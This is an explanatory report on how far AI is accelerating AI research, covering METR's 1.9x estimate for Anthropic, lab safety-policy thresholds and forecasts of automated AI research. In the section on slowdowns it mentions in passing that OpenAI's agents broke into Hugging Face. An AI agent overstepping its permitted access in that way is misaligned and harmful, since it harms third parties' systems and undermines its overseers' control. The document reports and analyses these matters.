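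Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is believable, since an exact account of why a lab is speeding up would help its rivals do the same. But without that information, readers have mainly a graph of benchmark scores, which METR did not find the most persuasive evidence. METR's judgement still deserves some weight beyond the graph because, by Mowshowitz's account, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and its 2025 trial had found that AI slowed developers down.

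### How a slope becomes a speed-up

The graph shows AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *α* is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. If *α* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 27% on one of difficulty 160. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' results connect their benchmarks.

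METR compared the growth of AECI since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's notes on the graph. METR's estimate of the speed-up then implies an earlier trend of about 15.3 points a year:

speed-up = 29 / 15.3 = 1.9x

Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the old rate. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup is 1.5x to 2.8x, which is equivalent to about 18 to 34 months of progress in one year.

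The ratio of two slopes measures a speed-up only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. This assumption has some support, because a steady rise in the index goes with exponential growth in time horizons. If time horizons had been doubling every six months, a slope 1.9 times as steep would mean a doubling about every three months. But people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and dprkay suspects this may push the index towards straight lines regardless of the underlying progress.

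METR's other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When it included models from all developers, it estimated a speed-up of 1.4x. METR offers two explanations for why this is lower than 1.9x. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9x an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so the comparison could hide some of its progress.

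Overall, METR concludes that the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. It limits this conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) also cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Agents have done much worse on open-ended research than on problems with an automatic score, so progress on open-ended research may not have doubled.

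### A faster trend or a single jump

Part of the speed-up could be a one-off. In 2026 Anthropic added the Mythos models, which are larger than its Opus models, and the first of them scored unusually well.

Suppose better methods raise a lab's score by 15 points a year, and one year the lab also trains a bigger model that adds another 14. The score rises by 29 points that year, which looks as if the pace has doubled. The next year it rises by 15 again, so a forecast based on the faster rate would overestimate that year's gain by 14 points.

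A jump combined with a smaller change in slope fits METR's data quite well. A jump alone doesn't explain the data, because Anthropic's newer internal models also kept improving faster than the old trend. When dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the graph with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster trend ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to use it, raised this to 1.69 times. In the first fit, the jump accounts for about 30% of what would otherwise look like a change in pace.

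The acceleration remains even without the Mythos models. The trend for the other models is even steeper, at 34.8 points a year, but it can't stay that steep for long without the smaller models overtaking the larger ones. The smaller models may be catching up because Anthropic can now train them on Mythos's output, which would be a real but temporary gain.

The evidence also covers few models. Two of the unreleased ones share dates with public models, and dprkay thinks they are versions of the same pretrained models. If so, they add less information than two separately pretrained models would. The graph seems to support a speed-up of between 1.5x and 2x for the year as a whole, and dprkay thinks progress may have run at about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

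### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Applied to the 1.9x estimate, that would mean:

speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72x

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration when it began in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can only test the guess against other explanations.

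Hiring is one of them. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor. But Anthropic was also hiring during the earlier period, so only hiring above the old trend could have raised the pace. If it had 30% more researchers than that trend predicts, software would improve about 16% faster, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour. If software makes up 0.6 of normal progress, the overall pace would rise by 9%. Even that is an overestimate, because adding researchers helps less than making the existing ones faster.

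A more serious alternative is that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, responds to METR's report by comparing the two companies' models on the public ECI. The slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before they answer. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. The slope for Anthropic's models didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025, so its speed-up might be the same reinforcement learning gain arriving a year later.

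This explanation fits with METR's lower estimate of 1.4x for all developers, since the industry's earlier pace would already include OpenAI's speed-up. It fits less well with Anthropic having sold reasoning models since February 2025, though Anthropic may not have used the method on a large scale until later. METR also saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area, so it had far better evidence than outsiders for judging this explanation. It still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

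The two explanations predict different rates of future progress. A lab can move only so much of its training compute into reinforcement learning, and dprkay thinks the share may already be too high to double again. If that shift caused the speed-up, progress should slow once the shift ends. If AI assistance caused it, progress should stay fast or speed up further as the models improve. One year of data is too little to distinguish between them.

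### AI or research compute

Tadepalli accepts that AI set off most of the acceleration but argues that METR gives it too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not in experiment compute. If AI makes each researcher *K* times as productive, Tadepalli reasons, a sensible lab will also want *K* times as much compute for experiments. With Greenblatt's formula, software progress then becomes:

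*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

Labour accounts for 55% of this gain (measured in logarithms) and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that this split attributes 44 percentage points of METR's 80% to AI and 36 to research compute. The other 20% of the acceleration remains unexplained.

The interviews give this some support. One Anthropic researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" to see which worked, and another reported being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. Working this way takes a lot of compute. But the 36% comes from a model of what a rational lab would do, and neither METR nor Anthropic has published how much research compute actually grew.

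The calculation also assumes that a lab can keep buying chips at the same price. In practice, a lab that wants more chips quickly has to outbid other buyers or take chips away from customers and training runs. If the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more chip, rises as the lab expands, the lab buys less compute and AI gets more of the credit. When the marginal cost is proportional to research compute raised to the power *η*, the same model gives:

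AI's share of the combined gain = (0.55 + *η*) / (1 + *η*)

| Rise in marginal cost with each doubling of research compute | AI's share of the combined gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% | 54% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

So AI's share of the whole acceleration stays below half only if the marginal cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. That looks optimistic in a year when the market price of a GPU-hour rose about 30%, though the market price is a rough guide to what one more chip costs Anthropic. Tadepalli acknowledges that a constant marginal cost is unlikely, but notes that it would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling before AI's share of the combined gain reached 80%. AI's share would be lower if labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than in the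 formula.

Anthropic's spending gives another rough check. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, reports Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Growth at the usual rate doesn't count as acceleration, because the earlier pace of progress already depended on it. For a 1.72x overall speed-up with software at 0.6 of normal progress, software has to improve 2.2 times as fast:

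(1.72 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 2.2

In Tadepalli's model, research compute would then also have to be 2.2 times its old trend. If that trend was fourfold growth per year, research compute would have grown almost ninefold in a year. Total compute grew only about fourfold, so research's share of the company's compute would have had to rise from, say, 30% to 66%, while sales to customers were also rising very quickly. That is possible, but it seems more likely that Anthropic expanded its research compute by less than would be optimal in the model.

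Tadepalli replies to this kind of objection that frontier labs think constantly about how to allocate their chips. AI could account for 80% of the combined gain only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a whole year. OpenAI's transfers in the summer show that labs can move chips between projects within weeks. But moving chips is easier than getting more of them, and a lab can't divert many from serving customers without losing revenue.

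AI's direct share of the acceleration is therefore probably above half but below METR's 80%. The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither gain, and AI caused the full 80%. If a government had held Anthropic's research compute to its old trend, the company would have kept its AI tools and lost only the gain from the extra chips. Tadepalli is interested in the second case and concludes that it is a reason to support rules that limit R&D compute.

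### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October, at most about three weeks before METR's assessment. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

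Google also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which leaves 12% that didn't. This doesn't show whether Google has automated more or less than Anthropic, where Claude leads 26% of work. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Google might count that as steering, in which case its 12% could describe more autonomy than Anthropic has.

A steady index also doesn't rule out a modest speed-up, which could easily go undetected with only a handful of models a year. A doubling would be much harder to miss. If Google's index is at all reliable, Google's progress in October was well short of METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

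By contrast, seven weeks after the first Gemini 4 release, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, so he was using the term in its loose sense.

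Google's release of four models in five weeks may reflect faster progress, but there are simpler explanations. AI can contribute a lot to a lab's progress without making it faster than before, if new ideas have also become harder to find. The models also offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so Google could have developed much of what they share at the same time and released them one after another, rather than completing four rounds of improvement. Agents that take over testing and debugging would shorten the work of preparing each model for release, even if the research moved no faster.

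The October report is better evidence on the pace of progress because it includes a measurement. Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable figure in November, and a chief executive in the middle of a run of launches has a reason to sound impressive. Any bias in a safety report would be toward understating progress, because a significant speed-up could bring the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

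### Thresholds in the labs' safety policies

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, to meet the threshold Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

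Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident in that statement than before, partly because models had begun to score so close to the maximum on its most concrete tests that the tests could not measure further improvement.

Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, which METR could read. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the 0.03 difference between 1.97 and two is meaningless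 when the confidence interval on METR's own later estimate is more than forty times as wide.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because a lab can be improving its models twice as fast while its current models still can't do catastrophic harm. METR had criticized Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

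By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Based on the policy and METR's assessment, Cotra thinks it already has. The case is good but not certain. A pace of 1.9x is close enough to two, and if AI accounts for 80%, or even 50%, of the speed-up, then the speed-up is "plausibly attributable" to AI. If the policy required AI *by itself* to double the pace, AI would fall short, at 1.72x on METR's central figures.

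The choice of baseline could also change the result in either direction. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when coding agents were already somewhat useful. If AI had sped up progress by 10% in that period, the pace since would be about 2.1 times the rate without AI. But the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI mattered, so the ratio would be lower if Anthropic had an earlier period of unusually fast progress.

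Other labs have set different thresholds. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave a doubling of progress from 2020–2024 rates as an example of a substantial acceleration. Google's steady index suggests that the company had not reached that pace by October. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set a much higher threshold for its "Critical" level. One way to reach it was to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. A lab moving at Anthropic's estimated pace would be less than halfway to that speed.

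Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself decides whether it has observed or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, and outside reviews come late. METR published its review of the August report 113 days after July 15, the date of the models it covers. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time.

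## Forecasts of when the research will be automated

Most published dates for AI taking over AI research fall between 2027 and the early 2030s, while dates from surveys about broader milestones are near the middle of the century. Forecasters disagree about how useful today's systems are, how fast they are improving and, to a surprising extent, which event they are forecasting.

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of when AI research will reach two milestones, and revises them every few months. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so good at programming that the leading lab would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can also do the rest of AI research, so well that the lab would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second milestone is harder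 to reach because it also requires research taste.

Neither milestone requires anyone to lose a job. A lab could have an Automated Coder and keep all its engineers, so outsiders couldn't tell from its headcount when it reached that milestone.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The project's model simulates the growth of a lab's effective compute. To predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute it requires, which nobody can measure. They therefore pick a measurable quantity that rises with effective compute and guess its value when the Automated Coder arrives.

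The first version, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), used METR's time horizons. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year, and that horizons were doubling every four months. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If a year of work is about 2,000 hours, the remaining distance is:

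log2(2,000 / 3.1) = 9.3 doublings

9.3 × 4 months = 37 months

Counting from that model's release in April 2026, the date is May 2029. Kokotajlo's earlier requirement of three years would add another six months.

But the doublings may not keep taking four months. The forecasters expect each one to take less time than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling would never reach one. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the same 9.3 doublings would take 25 months and end in May 2028. The 10% is only an illustration, and a few years of noisy data can't settle the true figure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this uncertainty one of the method's huge weaknesses. Another is that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite time horizon.

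In August the forecasters added two more methods. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Suppose an Automated Coder would arrive when that company's annualised revenue reached $1 trillion. Anthropic's was $30 billion at the end of March 2026. If it grew sixfold a year, within the forecasters' range of 5x to 7x, it would reach $1 trillion around March 2028. A threshold of $3 trillion would make the date seven months later.

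Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a lab sets aside for customers. A company could earn a trillion dollars from customer service and legal work with an AI that still needed human engineers to work with it.

The third method uses coding uplift, and the forecasters give it the most weight because they have a clearer idea of the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs without working out the results, and was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the methods aren't fully independent, because he chose the inputs for all three and they all use the same simulated growth in effective compute to turn a threshold into a date.

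### Working through the uplift method

Useless AI gives an uplift of 1x, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus one. Lifland and colleagues describe a simple version of the method in which this gain grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *M* is the uplift at the milestone and *d* is how long the gain takes to double, then:

months until the milestone = *d* × log2((*M* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a milestone at 20x:

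5 × log2(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

The Automated Coder would then arrive in May 2028. Uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November. Six months before the milestone, uplift would still be less than half its final value, so a lab could be close to an Automated Coder while its engineers still seemed indispensable.

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain, meaning uplift minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. If the forecasters date the model to when the trend would have reached its score, each doubling takes 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

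Staff probably exaggerate their uplift, but that doesn't necessarily distort the doubling time. If everyone reports twice the true gain in both surveys, the error cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the exaggeration grows between surveys, which could easily happen as people give agents more work that they would never have done themselves.

The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
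|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.5x | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Milestone is at 10x | 16 | December 2027 |
| Milestone is at 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters most, because the wait is proportional to it. If it were ten months instead of five, the wait would double. Halving today's gain or doubling the gain needed at the milestone would add only one doubling, which takes five months. Using 32x, the figure in the project's full model, instead of 20x would therefore make little difference.

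Varying the present uplift between 1.5x and 4x moves the forecast date by about a year. The 1.04x row, from METR's trial with open-source developers, looks like an exception because its gain is only 4% of the gain at 2x. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and few people would now defend so low a figure for a frontier lab.

The full model gives earlier dates than this formula because its doubling time can shrink as AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He thought his last adjustment of this kind, for AI 2027, had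 improved his forecast.

### How the dates have moved

AI 2027, a scenario the project published in April 2025, depicts an intelligence explosion in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but his median had already slipped to 2028, and others on the team expected it later. The post suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", though many readers took 2027 as the forecasters' central estimate.

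| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for the intelligence explosion | 2030, for a superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The last three rows are for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder.

The December dates were later mainly because the forecasters had rebuilt their model, and less because of new evidence about AI. With the new model, they expected AI to speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding.

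In April they moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. Time horizons had kept growing fast in newly tested models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The August update changed the methods more than the dates.

After METR assessed Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made progress at the company 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The forecasters now think they had underestimated this effect, which the December rebuild of the model had reduced. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, the harder of the two milestones, in 2027. They also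 give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

### The case for 2027

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher in November.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
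| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up now | February 2027 |

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, much of it from the same few months. If Anthropic had an unusually good year for reasons that won't recur, most of the dates in the table are too early. The methods also use different kinds of growth curve, and the choice of curve can affect the forecast dates as much as the data does.

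The date forecast from Anthropic's automation levels depends on the assumed growth curve. The AI-led share rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If it continues in a straight line, it reaches 90% around the end of November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 90% in February 2027. New technologies often spread along such a curve, but two points aren't enough to tell which shape is right. A Superhuman AI Researcher would presumably need full autonomy, which was still at zero in August, so there was no upward trend to extend.

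The February 2027 result has a different problem, because it treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose the model was right that a 1.7x speed-up had only a 4% chance. Suppose also that a study like METR's would find such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After a positive result, the chance that the speed-up is real is:

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

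The forecasters would answer that the model and its 4% figure were wrong, and they are probably right. But that makes it hard to put much trust in the model's next projections. Adding their estimate of a 1.2x speed-up in May already moves the projected date later, because it implies slower growth than the simulations usually have.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions how much uplift AI gives Anthropic's researchers now. He had earlier used a labour speed-up of 7x to explain METR's findings. Using Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, he calculates that losing this speed-up would be as bad for a lab as losing 91% of its experiment compute. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would give up that much compute to keep their AI.

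OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, its model from late 2025. The same formula turns this answer into a labour speed-up:

(1 / 0.7)^(0.45 / 0.55) = 1.34x

That is far below 7x, but it covers only the improvement since GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.4 times as fast as they would be without AI, the full speed-up would be about 1.9x. Researchers may also be no better at imagining a 30% cut in compute than at imagining working without AI. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

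With a November 2026 start and Kokotajlo's other inputs, a present uplift of 1.9x gives an Automated Coder in September 2028, and an uplift of 7x gives one in July 2027. These dates are rough because the method calls for coding uplift, while both figures are for research as a whole. Still, they show that disagreement about present uplift alone can move the forecast by more than a year.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought interprets METR's findings much as the AI Futures Project does. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasons that if AI already speeds up research more than he had thought, and is also improving faster, then full automation is closer for both reasons. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028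 if nobody slows down. That seems more reasonable than treating 2027 as the expected date. METR's results make 2027 a serious possibility, but forecasters who have moved their medians by years in both directions within 20 months should expect to move them again.

### OpenAI's targets

The Information reported that in autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

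The second system is supposed to be an automated AI researcher. Fortune (2026) describes it as able to set its own research questions, which is a large step up from carrying out well-defined tasks. But OpenAI expects it to work under human supervision, so it could arrive on time and still fall short of the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary.

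The 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks that Udinmwen reported gives some idea of the distance left. It suggests that the agents' 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own research was perhaps three hours in November. The 16 months to March 2028 leave room for four doublings at Kokotajlo's four-month pace:

3 hours × 2^4 = 48 hours

That is six working days, and the agents would still need help on half the tasks. An AI that sets its own research questions would presumably have to manage projects lasting months. For the horizon to reach about 500 hours, or a three-month project, by the deadline, it would have to double roughly every nine or ten weeks. On this evidence, March 2028 looks ambitious, although growth could be faster on real research tasks than on METR's tests, and occasional human check-ins might let agents manage much longer projects.

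OpenAI's dates are also targets rather than forecasts. OpenAI attached no probability to either date, and a company may choose a date partly to motivate staff or attract investors. Meeting the first target is only mild evidence that the company can judge its own progress a year ahead, because OpenAI both defined the intern and decided that it had built one.

### Later dates and broader milestones

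For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more of the research. People at frontier labs mostly thought the path was clear. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and some thought AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs.

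Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often thought having ideas would be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance, so it is hard to train a model to have one. Two others thought AI could generate plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. The agents' weak results on open-ended research in 2026 fit both views.

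People at labs see unreleased models and have watched old objections fail, as one of them pointed out in the interviews. But they have also chosen to work on this technology, at companies with a reason to impress investors. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, so the number who held each view is a poor guide to opinion in the field, and their arguments are more useful.

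Some of the milestones that these sceptical researchers said would change their minds are now close. One named a 40-hour time horizon, and another named a tenfold uplift for AI researchers. A year later, METR was measuring time horizons near the 16-hour limit of its tests, and Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold uplift. If the researchers stand by those milestones, some of them should now expect automation sooner than they did in 2025.

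In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Both dates assume that this agreement comes this century, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely.

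The definition is much broader than automated AI research. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. An AI that replaced every researcher at Anthropic would not meet the definition if it was a mediocre judge or therapist, or if Anthropic used it only internally.

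Someone could therefore expect automated AI research in 2028 and AGI in 2047 without contradiction. The dates would conflict only if automated research quickly led to AI that is good at everything else, which the AI Futures Project generally expects. Tadepalli points out that people with later dates usually dispute this step, because progress in other fields may depend on data that a lab can't produce by itself, and METR's findings at Anthropic don't address that dispute.

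The panel's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check, and they look too cautious. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. While the survey was still running, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The median expert also gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. At Kokotajlo's four-month pace, horizons would grow from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours in less than six months. These errors are a good reason to expect the panel's AGI dates to move earlier, but not to 2027, because most of the gap between the forecasts concerns work that METR's software tasks don't cover.

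In an even larger survey of AI researchers, the forecasts depended heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second milestone also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that hardly explains a 69-year gap. Many respondents had probably not thought hard about either date. A year before this survey, the median for the first milestone was 2060.

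Sarma and colleagues also criticize models like the AI Futures Project's, which have few past predictions to judge them by and little independent testing. They advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their plans. One trigger they suggest is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If AI-led work counts, Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold in August. The S-shaped curve through its figures crosses 50% in October 2026, and the straight line does so in February 2027.

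### What a deliberate slowdown would change

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, only some of its forecasters assumed this, so the older medians aren't strictly comparable with the newer ones. The November forecasts and Mowshowitz's expectation for 2028 are also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the arrival of AGI with no such condition, so its dates should include the chance that governments intervene. This difference may explain a few years of the gap between the forecasts, but hardly two decades.

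Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely should therefore expect automation later than the AI Futures Project's dates, even if its forecasts are sound. Lifland and colleagues, who made those forecasts, call for the whole industry to pause or pace development because they don't think companies are on course to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe.

How much a rule delayed automation would depend on what it restricted. Suppose that uplift grows in step with overall AI progress, that software supplies 0.6 of this progress and training compute the rest, and that Kokotajlo's 21 months began in August 2026. If a rule then held experiment compute at half of what labs had planned, Greenblatt's formula implies that software would improve at 73% of its normal pace:

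0.5^0.45 = 0.73

overall pace = 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 = 0.84

The Automated Coder would arrive in September 2028, only four months late. If the rule also stopped the growth of training compute, the overall pace would fall to 0.44 and the Automated Coder would not arrive until August 2030. A complete six-month pause would delay it by at most six months, and probably less, because researchers would keep thinking of ideas and test them when the pause ended.

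Labs may also choose to slow down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its security. It has promised to slow or stop development again if it can't make its systems safe enough, so the March 2028 target is also conditional. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed for pacing AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The hard part is getting every frontier developer to agree, since a lab that slows down alone mostly delays its own Automated Coder.

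## The delay between a research result and a released model

Forecasts of research automation describe events inside a lab, whose results customers see later. The *release lag* is the time from a research result to a publicly available model that uses it. For an improvement that needs a newly trained model, eight months is a reasonable central guess, though four or sixteen months is also plausible. Any estimate is partly guesswork because labs disclose how long some stages take but not others.

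A change in how a network passes information between its layers is among the slowest to reach a released model, because a lab usually can't add it to a model that is already trained.

### Before the main run

OpenAI lists the steps that lead up to "a core training run" but doesn't say how long they take. The computing needed for the larger tests sets a rough minimum for their duration.

Suppose the main run will use 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. The lab first tests the new design at a thousandth of that compute and then at a hundredth, using 5,000 chips:

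9,000 chip-days / 5,000 chips = 1.8 days

90,000 chip-days / 5,000 chips = 18 days

That is almost three weeks of computing before anyone has studied the results or repeated a test that went wrong. More chips would shorten the computing time, but other researchers want those chips too.

A design that passes must then wait for the next main run, since the lab can't easily change a network's structure once pretraining has begun. If the lab starts a run every 16 weeks and ideas become ready at random times, the average wait is eight weeks and the longest is 16. The lab will probably also stop accepting changes some time before the start, because a late change could spoil this run, which would cost $540 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

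### How long pretraining takes

Epoch AI has collected training times for well-known models up to July 2025.

| Model | Published | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days |
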